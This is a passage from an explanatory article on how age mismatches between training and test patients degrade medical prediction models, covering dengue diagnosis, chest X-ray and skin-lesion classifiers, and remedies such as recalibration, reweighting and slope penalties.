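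The Malaysian data suggest that dengue does not become more likely with each year of adult life, so they don't support the ranking. Ngim, Husain and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid testing requires clinical evaluation for accurate diagnosis of dengue disease*, found that each extra year of age multiplied the odds of dengue by 1.00 (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.02).

In Indonesia, unlike in Vietnam, patients with dengue were younger on average than those without. *Dengue viral infection in Indonesia* (Utama, Lukman and colleagues, 2019) reports a mean age of 19 among patients with dengue and 25.6 among all patients, which implies about 29 for those without dengue. With the Vietnamese slope for age, that gap of nearly ten years would add about 1.3 to the average score of the patients without dengue. If the blood counts differ as much as they did in Vietnam, this would almost cancel the 1.43 that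 they contribute and produce an AUROC close to 0.5.

Immunity may explain part of the reversal. Utama and colleagues found signs of past dengue infection in 40% of patients under 5, about 90% of those aged 12 to 25 and almost all of those over 25. The virus has four types, so people can be infected more than once, but older patients have had more chances to become immune to several types.

The Thai children's slope was probably steeper than the Vietnamese one. Each year of age multiplied the odds of dengue by 1.35 in Park and colleagues' model, which had more inputs, compared with 1.15 in the Vietnamese formula. With only 257 children, the Thai slope was also less certain, for the same reason as in the invented study of young adults.

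Tuan and colleagues had warned that their model, because it uses age, would probably perform poorly where dengue mostly affects different age groups than in southern Vietnam.

### Why the adult model worked on children

The Malaysian model was trained only on adults, yet it predicted well for the Vietnamese and Thai children. Lu and colleagues suggest that a wide age range in training may make it easier to extrapolate to younger patients. A flat age slope is a simpler explanation. If age has almost no effect in the model, extrapolating to age 5 barely changes the predictions, and the model ranks children by their blood counts.

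The interval that Ngim and colleagues found has an upper end of 1.02 for the odds ratio per year of age. Even at that value, the log-odds would differ by only 0.28 between a child of 1 and a child of 15. The interval comes from an analysis of age alone, so the slope in the three-input model may differ a little. The adult model does fail to capture the real rise in dengue with age among the children.

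The performance of the children's models collapsed on the Indonesian and Philippine patients but not on the Malaysian adults. In Malaysia, patients with dengue were slightly older than the rest (median age 31.0 against 28.9), so a model whose predicted risk rose with age did not systematically assign higher risk to patients without dengue. The harm from extrapolation therefore depends on the age slope the model learned and on how age relates to dengue among the new patients.

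### Restricting the test to the training ages

Lu and colleagues addressed the age mismatch by retesting the children's models on only the Indonesian and Philippine patients under 16, and the Malaysian model on only those over 16. The AUROC rose, and pairings with similar age ranges all reached about 0.75 or more, close to the results within each dataset. Lu and colleagues conclude that the age range in the training data should be about the same as that of the new patients, or wider.

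However, a model limited to patients under 16 would give no prediction for well over half of the patients at the Indonesian hospitals. Similar patient ages also do not guarantee that a model will work well at another hospital. *Prognostic prediction of dengue hemorrhagic fever in pediatric patients*, a 2025 study of children at two Thai hospitals, found that models trained on a hospital's own data predicted severe dengue there better than models trained on the other hospital's data.

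Matching the ages also left many models with poorly placed cut-offs, the probabilities above which a model predicts dengue. Tuan and colleagues set their cut-off at 33.3%, which is the right choice if missing a case of dengue is twice as bad as a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of patients with dengue whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without dengue whom it clears.

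Under the Vietnamese formula, a patient with the typical blood counts of a child without dengue passes that cut-off at about age 13. The model would therefore flag most adults, giving high sensitivity and very low specificity. Restricting the ages removes this cause of the imbalance, but Lu and colleagues found that sensitivity and specificity often remained far apart. In one case, they applied a cut-off of 64% to young patients from the Philippine data, where the overall dengue rate was 16.3%. That cut-off had been chosen for Thai children, 60.7% of whom had dengue.

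### Correcting for a different dengue rate

The number of dengue cases can change quickly with the seasons and during outbreaks. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) gives this as a reason to update a dengue model's predictions. The usual correction multiplies the odds by a constant, as in the earlier example of a test at two base rates. It assumes that only the disease rate has changed, not the measurements of sick or healthy people (label shift). If r₀ is the dengue rate in the training data and r₁ the rate among the new patients, the corrected probability is

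p′ = (r₁/r₀)p / [(r₁/r₀)p + ((1 − r₁)/(1 − r₀))(1 − p)]

For a model trained on the Thai children and used at the overall Philippine rate, r₁/r₀ is 0.163/0.607, or 0.27, and (1 − r₁)/(1 − r₀) is 0.837/0.393, or 2.13. A prediction of 64% becomes

0.27 × 0.64 / (0.27 × 0.64 + 2.13 × 0.36) = 18%

The Thai cut-off of 64% therefore corresponds to a risk of about 18% at the Philippine rate, close to the 21% cut-off that gave the best balance within the Philippine data.

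Lu and colleagues matched the ages where they could, then applied this correction to all 28 pairings. The predicted probabilities fit better in 20 of them. The correction does not change the AUROC, so it could not have fixed the Thai model's poor discrimination in the Indonesian adults.

The label-shift assumption may explain some of the eight failures. The median age of patients with dengue was 9 in Vietnam and 31 in Malaysia, so their measurements differed, and no age restriction can match two datasets that do not overlap in age. The patients without dengue differed too. In Vietnam, they were outpatients whose doctors thought dengue was possible. The Philippine data came from *A prospective observational study of community-acquired bacterial bloodstream infections in Metro Manila*, which enrolled patients suspected of having bacteria in the blood.

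The correction also requires the dengue rate among the new patients, which a clinic may not know. Lu and colleagues tried to estimate it from the model's predictions for them. The median estimates from two published methods were 28% and 20% too high. Averaging the uncorrected predictions gave a median error of 2%, but was still unreliable for individual pairings, especially when the test patients were Thai or Malaysian.

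### What dropping age would have done

Lu and colleagues report no direct comparison of the same model with and without age. All four lists of inputs they tried include age. For the longer lists, they also ran an automatic search that could drop inputs, but the resulting model could differ from the full one in several inputs, so comparing the two might not isolate the effect of age.

The Vietnamese formula gives a rough idea of what dropping age would have done. Without the age term, it ranks the two invented adults correctly, because only their blood counts differ. Age supplies 28% of the difference in log-odds between the typical child with dengue and the typical child without it (0.56 of 1.98). A model refitted without age would recover part of this, because the blood counts carry some of the same information as age. Each year of age multiplies the odds of dengue by 1.24 when age is the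 only input, but by 1.15 when the counts are in the model. Dropping age would therefore probably have made the model somewhat worse for children and much better for the Indonesian adults.

For adults alone, leaving age out looks reasonable. Ngim and colleagues' final model has seven inputs, including rash, low blood counts and recent dengue among family or neighbours, but not age. Its AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the three-input model on the same patients, though the extra inputs may account for the whole difference. The narrow interval around the age effect is better evidence for leaving age out, because it allows only a small effect across the ages of most of these patients.

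The tree in *Decision Tree Algorithms Predict the Diagnosis and Outcome of Dengue Fever* also leaves out age. It sorts patients by platelet count, white cell count, temperature and other measurements, and had a sensitivity of 71.2% and a specificity of 90.1%. However, its 188 Vietnamese patients all had severe forms of dengue, and every patient without dengue came from another study, so the tree may have partly learned to distinguish the two studies.

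Leaving out age does not help much if a close substitute stays in. When Lu and colleagues trained a model with 11 inputs on the Vietnamese children, its AUROC on the Philippine and Malaysian patients fell below 0.5. One input was body weight, which rises with age in childhood, so a weight slope learned from children could misrank adults just as an age slope does. Lu and colleagues do not identify the cause, and other inputs may have contributed.

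Another option, which Lu and colleagues did not test, is to keep age but treat everyone over 15 as 15. The model then keeps the age effect among children but ranks adults by blood counts alone. In the example, the 20-year-old with dengue gets 74% and the 45-year-old without it gets 40%. The order is right, but 40% is still above the cut-off, so the model would need recalibrating on adults.

Lu and colleagues found that logistic regression was the most vulnerable to mismatched ages of the three methods they tried. A support vector machine, which scores new patients by their similarity to certain training patients, was less sensitive.

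In heart failure, a model without an age feature has transferred well in some tests and poorly in others. *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence* (Karabayir and Akbilgic, 2025) compared a neural network that reads only an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) with a risk score that uses age and other risk factors. Both came from the same study of Americans with a mean age of 54. The AUROC for predicting heart failure within ten years was 0.76 for the network and 0.80 for the score in that study, and 0.77 and 0.71 in hospital patients with a mean age of 64. Age may not explain the score's decline, because the hospital's records may have contained wrong or missing diagnoses, which would harm the score but not the network.

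A second network, trained on adults to detect existing heart failure, is a closer parallel to the dengue tests. At another hospital, its AUROC for hearts with severely weakened pumping was 0.92 in adults and 0.97 in children. For heart failure with normal pumping strength, its AUROC was 0.73 in adults and 0.64 in children. The results for children are uncertain because only 60 of their recordings showed the first condition and 37 the second.

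## Chest X-ray models trained on adults and tested on children

The dengue models performed poorly when researchers trained them on children and applied them to adults. Medical imaging usually has the opposite mismatch, where developers train models on images of adults and doctors may then use them on children. Most of these models take only the image as input, so they have no age feature to keep or drop. The image itself is a proxy for age, but that helps only if the training data included patients of a similar age.

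### How few children the public datasets contain

Developers of imaging models often start from public datasets. Hua, Heller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 203 of them in *Underrepresentation of children in public medical imaging datasets* (*Nature Health*) and found that 33% gave no patient ages. The 135 datasets with usable ages included 6,026 children among 512,608 patients, or 1.2%, according to AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*. Only five datasets were for children alone. Children have about 4% of the imaging examinations in the United States, so the datasets under-represent them even relative to how often hospitals scan them.

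The same team's preprint, *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025), reported 4,558 children among 489,743 patients (0.9%). The table shows the number of adult images per child image in the preprint and in the published study. The published study's ratios come from *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026), a summary by Cincinnati Children's, the hospital where Erdman works.

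| Type of image | Preprint, October 2025 | Published study, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 6 | 6 |
| X-ray | 47 | 128 |
| MRI | 295 | 298 |
| CT | 302 | 317 |

Ratios like these can depend heavily on a single dataset. In the preprint's count, 70% of the children's X-rays came from a competition to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, which are little use for training a model to read chests. Without that dataset, the ratio would have been about 157 instead of 47.

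The available training data for some tasks includes almost no children. In a Microsoft Research blog post with the same title as the preprint, Lu, Hua and Erdman report finding almost 19,000 MRI images suitable for training models to diagnose disease, five of which showed children.

### Why the models flagged healthy babies

The team also tested how a model trained on adults behaves with children. They trained neural networks to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, using four large sets of mostly adult chest X-rays: one from Vietnam, one from Spain and two from the United States. Each network gives an X-ray a score. For each network, the team chose the cut-off that maximized sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's J) on X-rays set aside for this purpose.

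They then applied the networks, with the same cut-offs, to X-rays of healthy children aged 0 to 10 from a hospital in Vietnam. None of these children had an enlarged heart, so every positive result was false. The false-positive rate was highest in children under 2 and fell steadily with age. Lu, Hua and Erdman put it at up to 50% for ages 0 to 1.

The correlation between age and false-positive rate was −0.93 after the team rescaled the rates to make the four networks comparable. The rates therefore fell in nearly a straight line as age rose, but the correlation does not measure how far they fell. The pattern was the same whichever adult dataset the team trained on. The team found no consistent age pattern among healthy adults, although audits of other adult X-ray models have found differences between age bands.

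The likely cause is anatomy. Doctors judge heart size on an X-ray by the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. In adults, they usually treat a ratio above 0.5 as a sign of enlargement. A baby's heart fills more of the chest, and a ratio of up to about 0.6 can be normal in a newborn. A ratio of 0.55 is therefore unremarkable in a newborn but suspicious in an adult. A network trained only on adults has no examples from which to learn this difference.

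At a false-positive rate of 50%, a positive result is almost useless. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 babies have an enlarged heart and the network detects all of them. It also flags 490 of the 980 healthy babies, so only 20 of its 510 positive results (4%) are correct.

The team tested one other explanation, which was that hospitals use less radiation on children and this can reduce the contrast of their X-rays. Adjusting the children's images to match the contrast of the adult ones did not remove the high false-positive rates. Differences between the Vietnamese hospital and the hospitals that supplied the training data might raise the rate for all the children, but would not easily explain why it was highest in the youngest. Babies also can't hold a deep breath for an X-ray, which makes the lungs look smaller and the heart relatively wider. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the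 effect of heart size.

Giving the networks an age feature would probably not have helped, because the training data contained too few infants for a network to learn that a cardiothoracic ratio of 0.55 is normal at that age. The feature could even have made the errors worse. Among adults the ratio tends to rise with age, and a model that extended this trend to younger ages would set the normal ratio lowest for babies.

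### Other adult models tested on children

*Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a review in *European Radiology*, covers 20 studies that ran models trained on adults on children without adapting them. All but two reported worse results in children, and results were usually worst in the youngest.

Candemir and co-workers' study of a program that outlines the lungs on chest X-rays gives the clearest breakdown by age. The table uses the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the program's outline and an expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect match scores 100%. The adapted version of the program uses lung shapes adjusted to suit children.

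| Age | Children's X-rays | Adult program | Adapted program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 52 | 36.8% | 86% |
| 2 to 10 | 67 | 83.2% | 92.5% |
| 11 to 17 | 42 | 93.8% | 94.5% |

The model trained on adults scored 95.4% on adults, almost as high on teenagers, and less than half that on infants. A single average for all children would hide this difference.

A test of a commercial product also supports the enlarged-heart result. Shin and co-workers tested a chest X-ray program approved for adults on 2,273 children's X-rays. Its accuracy was 87.5%, compared with the manufacturer's reported 97 to 99% for adults. Children aged 2 or under accounted for 81.5% of the wrong results. When Shin's team left out those children and ignored the program's findings of enlarged hearts, accuracy rose to 96.9%.

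Children's anatomy does not explain every drop in performance. Hardie and co-workers tested a program that finds lung nodules (small growths) on CT scans. It detected 95.5% of nodules in adults and 53.1% in children, but the children's nodules averaged 5.4 mm in diameter, compared with 11.0 mm in adults. A program that misses small nodules would miss them in adults too. Salman and co-workers tested a commercial program on 12- to 18-year-olds. It detected 39% of all nodules, and 68% after the researchers excluded nodules smaller than it was designed to detect.

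The evidence for the two exceptions is also limited. A program for judging thyroid lumps performed about as well in young patients as in adults, but the young patients' mean age was 15.5. A program that outlines organs in the head and neck did equally well in both groups, but the researchers had scans from only 26 children.

Laborie and colleagues point out that most imaging models are less accurate on data from elsewhere, whatever the patients' ages. Many of the 20 studies also took their adult results from earlier publications, so the children and adults differed in hospital and equipment as well as age. Comparisons between age bands within one set of children avoid most of this problem and are the best evidence that age itself matters.

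### Merged datasets that lost their ages

Developers of large general-purpose models often combine public datasets. Erdman and colleagues found that 16 of the 180 datasets in their preprint reused images from other public datasets. For eight of the 16, the original datasets included patients' ages, but all eight merged versions omitted them.

Without patients' ages, an auditor can't calculate a model's error rates by age group from the merged data alone. Suppose a merged dataset has 10,000 X-rays of healthy people, 120 of them babies, and a model wrongly flags half of the babies and 10% of everyone else. The overall false-positive rate is 10.5%, and an auditor who sees only this figure could think the model was just slightly worse on adults.

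Developers can look up a patient's age in the source dataset only if the merged files still identify the source image. Without ages, they also cannot tell how many of their images show children. MedSAM, a general model for outlining structures in medical images, drew on 26 public datasets with almost 1.6 million image–outline pairs. Erdman and colleagues went back to the original datasets and estimated that they included 14 children among 8,508 patients.

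Lu, Hua and Erdman suggest that dataset creators either don't consider age important or worry that it could identify patients. However, the US privacy rule does not require hospitals to remove a child's age in years.

The same arithmetic applies to the medical question sets that developers use to test language models. Suppose 50 of a set's 1,000 questions are about children, and a model answers 90% of the adult questions correctly but only 60% of the children's questions. Its overall score is 88.5%. Scoring the children's questions separately would reveal the gap, but with only 50 questions the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 percentage points. A test with so few questions about children therefore can't show that a model is safe for them or measure precisely how unsafe it is. Laborie and colleagues name errors that such a test could miss, including wrong drug doses and failure to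 recognise the signs of rare childhood diseases.

### A heart model trained mostly on children

A model trained mostly on children can still work on adults. *An ECG foundation model for generalizable cardiac function prediction across the lifespan* (2026) describes ECG-Fyler, a network trained on electrocardiograms that came mostly from children. The researchers tested how well it detected weak pumping in adults from outside the training data. They measured pumping by ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. With a threshold of 40%, the AUROC was 0.83.

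The researchers then fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on less than 10% of the outside data. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 (confidence interval 0.86 to 0.88) for a threshold of 45%, compared with 0.85 (0.84 to 0.87) for an earlier model trained entirely at that site. The intervals overlap, so the two models may be equally good, but the fine-tuned one needed only a small amount of local data. Because the thresholds differ, the rise from 0.83 to 0.87 can't be credited to fine-tuning alone.

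Models can transfer from adults to children as well as from children to adults. In the study by Karabayir and Akbilgic, an electrocardiogram network trained on adults detected severely weakened pumping well in children. The AUROC also measures only ranking, while the enlarged-heart networks failed at a fixed cut-off. Those networks might still rank a sick baby above a healthy one, but the experiment on them could not test this because all of its children were healthy.

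### Devices labelled for children

In the United States, 17% of authorised AI medical devices have a label that covers children, according to Erdman and colleagues. Laborie and colleagues cite a 2024 count of 149 devices labelled for children. Developers had tested 28 of these on data that included children and 22 on adults alone, and gave no information about the other 99. Together with the 17% figure, this implies that about 3% of all authorised AI devices had both a label for children and published evidence of testing on them. An earlier count cited by Lu, Hua and Erdman gives almost the same share, 22 of 692.

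The share with a clear label is even smaller among radiology devices, at 4 of 213 in another review that Laborie and colleagues cite. Doctors can't easily make up for this by reading the research on a product. Asia Research News' *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* describes a review in which 77 of 545 studies of commercial radiology products gave patients' demographic details and analysed subgroups.

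In a viewpoint covered by Health Imaging's *Radiologists want ‘immediate’ action to ensure AI is safe*, Sammer and her co-authors asked for public documents to state, at a minimum, the ages for which each device is intended. Six radiology societies have gone further, calling for safety ratings specific to children and monitoring after products go on sale, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Diagnosis, Risk Stratification, and Prognosis of Neuroblastoma*, a review of research on a childhood cancer.

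### Weighing the remedies

The most obvious remedy is more data from children, and the amount needed can be modest if developers start from an adult model. idw's *KI in der Kindermedizin* (2026), a German press release, describes a model that checks the position of breathing tubes on chest X-rays. The adult version had an average error of 4.30 cm on newborns, about the length of a newborn's windpipe. Researchers fine-tuned it with nearly 3,000 X-rays from 30 newborn intensive care units in 20 countries, and the average error fell to 0.67 cm. They trained the model on each hospital's images in turn, so no patient data had to leave a hospital.

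This approach also avoids some of the privacy rules that keep children's images out of public datasets. It will be harder to repeat for rare diseases, because a hospital may have only a handful of images of an uncommon tumour, while every baby on a ventilator provides an example of a breathing tube. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging*, companies also have less reason to pay for such work, because hospitals scan fewer children than adults.

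Fine-tuning on children alone can make a model slightly worse for adults. When Bermudez and co-workers did this with a program that outlines brain regions, its Dice score rose from 0.82 to 0.90 in children but fell from 0.715 to 0.698 in adults. Adding adult scans to the fine-tuning data gave 0.89 in children and 0.704 in adults. A hospital that treats both groups might reasonably prefer the model fine-tuned on both.

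A separate model for children seems worthwhile mainly for the youngest. In a lung-outlining study by Rajaraman and co-workers, training on children alone gave a Dice score of 0.93 for those under 2, compared with 0.64 to 0.88 when the training data included adults. For ages 11 to 17, the model trained on adults did as well as the one trained on children (0.98 and 0.97). The test sets for the retrained models had only 11 X-rays in each of these age groups, so the exact scores are uncertain. On CT scans, Kumar and co-workers found that a model trained on children and one trained on both children and adults did not differ significantly when tested on children, and the mixed model kept its accuracy in adults.

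Hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial product, but they may be able to change its cut-off. Shin and co-workers tried this with the chest X-ray program in children aged 2 or under. The standard cut-off of 15% detected only half of the cases of pneumothorax, a leak of air that can collapse a lung, while a cut-off of 11%, chosen for children, detected 60%. The program's AUROC across all children was at least 0.973 for each type of finding, which did not reveal the poor detection in the youngest. For enlarged hearts, babies would need a higher cut-off than the standard one. Choosing it would require X-rays of babies who do have enlarged hearts, because a cut-off high enough to clear healthy babies might also clear sick ones.

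A device can be labelled as adults-only without new data, but doctors often use adult products on children when nothing else exists. An age limit based on evidence could exclude fewer patients. Shin's results suggest that the chest X-ray program could be suitable from about age 3 if doctors ignore its findings on heart size. But the team measured the 96.9% accuracy on the same X-rays they had used to decide which patients and findings to exclude, so the program would probably do somewhat worse with children at another hospital.

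## Skin-lesion models trained on deliberately skewed age mixes

The chest X-ray networks that flagged healthy babies had almost no babies in their training data. Age skew is often milder, with every age band present but some small, and the usual advice is to balance the ages. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, tested how far balancing helps. They trained neural networks to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in dermoscopic images (photographs taken through a magnifying instrument).

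### Three age mixes from one archive

Raumanns and colleagues started with the ISIC archive, a public collection of skin images. After they removed duplicates and multiple images of the same patient, 35,884 lesions remained, 7,074 of them malignant. They used linear programming, a method for maximising a quantity under constraints, to select the largest possible training sets with a chosen share of each age band. Each set had equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, and of male and female patients. The counts for each band below are the reported totals multiplied by the reported shares.

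| Age band | Younger mix | Balanced mix | Older mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 1,659 (35%) | 824 (20%) | 117 (5%) |
| 51–60 | 1,422 (30%) | 824 (20%) | 235 (10%) |
| 61–70 | 948 (20%) | 824 (20%) | 470 (20%) |
| 71–80 | 474 (10%) | 824 (20%) | 704 (30%) |
| 81 and over | 237 (5%) | 824 (20%) | 822 (35%) |
| All ages | 4,740 | 4,120 | 2,348 |

In an ordinary dataset, age bands can differ in size, cancer rate and share of men, so a poor result for one band has several possible causes. Here the three training mixes share the same source, sex ratio and cancer rate. The team tested the models from all three mixes on the same 1,020 images, a fifth from each band, and repeated the whole procedure with five random splits. Any change in a band's result from one mix to another must therefore come from the training data.

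The design's one flaw is that the older mix has only about half as many images as the other two. It also has no more images of people over 80 than the balanced mix (822 against 824), probably because the archive had no more. Going from the balanced to the older mix therefore only removes images of younger patients, so the comparison can't show whether more images of the oldest patients would help. The team's parallel experiment on sex avoided this problem by keeping every training set at about 3,500 images.

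### Results by age and by sex

The AUROC fell with age under all three mixes. The youngest band always had the highest AUROC and the oldest band the lowest, and the bands over 60 were generally below 0.85. The one exception to the trend was in the balanced mix, where the plain network did better at ages 71 to 80 than the trend would suggest. The paper plots these results but does not test them for significance, because five runs per condition are too few.

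Balancing helped a little. The plain network did better on ages 71 to 80 when it trained on 824 images from that band rather than 474. But people over 80 still had the worst results after their training images increased from 237 to 824, and the youngest band still had the best results in the older mix, where it had only about 117 images.

A plain network trained on equal numbers of men and women did about equally well for both, whereas balancing the ages did not remove the age gap. A network trained only or mostly on men was much better at diagnosing men. One trained only on women was better at diagnosing women, by a smaller margin, but training sets with 75% or 95% women gave women no advantage.

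Raumanns and colleagues suggest that wrinkles, pigment changes and altered blood vessels in older skin hide the signs of cancer. They present this as an assumption and did not test it directly, for example by measuring wrinkles or pigment in each image and checking whether the networks made more errors where there was more of either. Their results on 1,179 smartphone photographs from Brazil only partly support the idea. The networks again did best on the youngest age band, but their results on the other four were about equal and did not decline steadily with age. This is weak evidence either way, because the oldest band contained only 39 benign lesions.

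The width of the age bands may also matter, since the youngest covers 50 years and the next three cover ten each. Raumanns and colleagues note that malignant lesions in the youngest band came mostly from people near 50, while the benign ones came from all ages. A network that can estimate age from skin could therefore rank many of these lesions correctly without using the lesion. Estimating age would help it much less between 71 and 80.

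### Predicting age as a second task, or removing it

The team trained every network in three ways. None took age as an input, so age could affect them only through the images and the training objective.

The plain method minimises the error in the cancer prediction, L_cancer. The "reinforcing" method adds a second output, the patient's predicted age, and minimises L_cancer + L_age, where L_age is the squared error in predicted age. The reasoning is that features useful for two related tasks should be more general than features useful for one.

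Adversarial training tries to do the opposite, which is to remove information about age. A second output again predicts age, and training adjusts it to make r², the squared correlation between predicted and true age, as high as possible. At the same time, training adjusts the shared layers that feed both outputs to minimise

L_cancer + λr²

where λ sets how heavily predictable age counts against the network. In principle this goes further than dropping the age feature, because it also targets age proxies in the image.

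The overall AUROCs of the three methods were within 0.06 of one another. The plain and reinforcing networks were slightly ahead, the adversarial results varied most from run to run, and the decline with age appeared in all three. The comparison may be a little unfair to the two alternatives, because the team tuned the training settings on the plain network and reused them for the others. The team also did not measure how much age information remained in the adversarial networks, so adversarial training may have failed to remove it, or removing it may not close the gap.

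The reinforcing network predicted age poorly, with an average error of 15.3 years after training on the younger mix, 13.4 on the balanced mix and 14.3 on the older one. If the average patient in the youngest band was about 40, guessing 65 for everyone in the test set would give an error of about 13.5 years.

Age-prediction errors were largest for the age bands that were rare in training, so accuracy followed the training mix. Within the youngest band, the correlation between predicted and true age was 0.35, 0.47 and 0.71 for the younger, balanced and older mixes. In every other band it was 0.11 or less. Raumanns and colleagues interpret the 0.71 correlation as a sign that the network uses age as a shortcut. The correlation shows that the network can extract age from these images, but not that its cancer prediction depends on age. It is also consistent with the idea that the wide youngest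 band is easier partly because age varies so much within it.

### Reweighting and oversampling

Raumanns and colleagues balanced their data by leaving images out. Developers with less data usually keep all of it and make the rare patients count for more, by reweighting or oversampling. Oversampling adds copies of the rare patients' records or creates artificial records by interpolating between real ones.

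Both methods increase variance, meaning that the result depends more on which patients happened to be in the dataset. Suppose a dataset has 950 younger patients and 50 older ones, and the developers want the two groups to count equally. Dividing each group's target share by its training share gives each older patient a weight of 0.5/0.05, or 10, and each younger one 0.5/0.95, or 0.53. If the model's error on individual patients has a variance of 1 in both groups, the variance of the weighted average error is

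¼ × (1/950 + 1/50) = 0.0053

With 500 patients from each group, the variance would be 0.001. The weighted dataset of 1,000 patients is therefore only as informative as a balanced dataset of 190. Including each older patient 19 times gives the same average and variance, because the data still include only 50 older people.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) prove in *Representation Matters* that if errors vary equally within each group, any unequal weighting gives a higher variance than collecting the right mix of patients and weighting them equally. They also tested this on skin images from the ISIC archive, dividing patients at age 55. The overall error rose sharply when patients aged 55 and over made up less than 20% of the training set. Reweighting helped most in such extreme cases, but less than a better mix of patients did.

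In *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, oversampling under-represented women also left the performance gap between the sexes in place and sometimes lowered overall performance.

### Duplicating deaths in one age band

A more targeted kind of oversampling had some success. Afrose, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*, duplicated only the patients who belonged to a chosen group and had the rarer outcome, such as people aged 90 and over who died. For each group they trained 20 models, with 0 to 19 extra copies of these patients, and picked one using data without duplicates. They used 14,681 intensive care records to predict death in hospital and 199,000 breast cancer records to predict death within five years.

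The hospital model's sensitivity (the share of deaths it predicted) rose from 0.51 to 0.66 among patients aged 90 and over. The breast cancer model's sensitivity rose from 0.58 to 0.75 among patients in their forties. Giving the same patients extra weight instead of duplicating them had a similar effect, as expected, raising it to 0.76. Reweighting deaths at every age made almost no difference for this age group.

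Part of the gain probably came from accepting more false alarms to miss fewer deaths. Duplicating only deaths raises a band's death rate in the training data, so the model predicts a higher risk for everyone in that band. Among patients under 30, who made up 4% of the hospital data, only 9% of those the original model predicted would die did so, compared with 40% for all ages. Duplication increased sensitivity for this band, but the model misclassified more survivors, and the average of sensitivity and specificity fell.

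Duplication did not improve predictions for breast cancer patients aged 90 and over. Nearly 60% of them died within five years, so death was already the more common outcome. The original model correctly predicted 91% of the deaths but only half of the survivals, and adding more death records would worsen that imbalance. Afrose and colleagues also tried training on a single group's records alone, but this did worse than the original model on almost every measure.

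### Chest X-ray models trained on younger and tested on older patients

Raumanns and colleagues kept the test ages fixed. In *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) increased the difference between the training and test ages in steps. They trained networks to find enlarged hearts in one public set of chest X-rays (MIMIC) and fluid around the lungs in another (CheXpert).

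Let z be a patient's age, scaled from 0 for the youngest to 1 for the oldest. The chance of selecting a patient was proportional to e^(−γz) for training and e^(γz) for testing. (The paper's formulas have the signs reversed, but its text describes younger training patients and older test patients.) At γ = 0 there is no shift. At γ = 8, a patient is less than half as likely to enter the training set, and more than twice as likely to enter the test set, as one who is younger by a tenth of the age range.

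After one pass through the data, the networks found disease more easily in older patients but were also more often wrong about healthy older patients. In both cases they leaned towards flagging the old. Kurian and colleagues tried to flatten this trend. For each image they calculated the difficulty g = |p − y|, the distance between the predicted probability p and the true label y (1 for sick, 0 for healthy). In every small batch of training images, and separately for sick and healthy patients, they fitted the line

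g ≈ α + βz

and added a penalty for its slope to the usual prediction error:

loss = prediction error + 1.2 × (C₁β₁² + C₀β₀²)

The subscripts 1 and 0 stand for sick and healthy patients. C is close to 0 when a batch contains a narrow range of ages, which would make the slope unreliable. Images far from the general trend also count for less in the fit. This penalty acts only on the straight-line trend in difficulty, whereas adversarial training tries to remove all information about age.

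The table shows how much the odds of flagging a patient change per decade of age, averaged over sick and healthy patients. Zero means no trend with age. Balanced batches repeat or omit images to give each batch an even spread of ages. Worst-band training minimises the error of whichever ten-year age band has the highest error.

| Method | MIMIC, γ = 0 | γ = 4 | γ = 8 | CheXpert, γ = 0 | γ = 4 | γ = 8 |
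|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 32.2% | 32.3% | 32.3% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
| Balanced batches | 30.9% | 36.1% | 38.0% | 12.3% | 12.7% | 15.6% |
| Adversarial | 21.7% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 11.8% | 13.0% | 17.6% |
| Worst-band training | 21.3% | 28.6% | 35.9% | 12.5% | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Slope penalty | 17.7% | 21.3% | 23.5% | 7.5% | 7.2% | 8.8% |

The plain network's age trend barely changed as the shift grew, so the skewed training ages did not cause the trend. The shift affected the remedies more. On MIMIC, adversarial training had lost its advantage by γ = 8, and balanced batches were worse than using no remedy, probably because the batches then repeat the same few older patients. This is the variance problem in the example of 50 patients.

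The slope penalty worked best in every column and lowered AUROC by an average of only 0.34 points on MIMIC and 0.15 on CheXpert (on a scale of 100). Even with the penalty, the network's AUROC on MIMIC fell from 79.0 to 76.0 as the shift increased from γ = 0 to γ = 8, though a test set concentrated at older ages may account for some of that drop.

A trend with age is not always a fault. When a disease is more common in older people, a model with accurate probabilities will flag more of them, including more of the healthy ones. Kurian and colleagues do not report calibration, so it is unclear whether flattening the trend made the predicted risks more accurate or less.

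### Too few examples or a harder task

A model can do worse in one age band because it had too few examples from that band, or because the task is harder there. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, express this by splitting a group's average error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Variance is the error that comes from which patients happened to be in the training set, and it shrinks as the group gets more patients. Bias is the error of a model that cannot fit the group's pattern, for example because it is too simple. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with unlimited data, because the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. If noise differs between two groups, no model can give them equal errors without new information or deliberately making the model less accurate for one of them.

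A learning curve helps to tell the causes apart. The developer trains the model repeatedly on larger and larger samples and plots each band's error against the number of its patients, n. Chen and colleagues found that such curves usually follow

error = αn^(−β) + δ

where δ is the plateau that the error approaches. Here are two invented bands of older patients with the same error at first:

| Older patients in training | Too few examples: 0.05 + 1/√n | Harder task: 0.12 + 0.3/√n |
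|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
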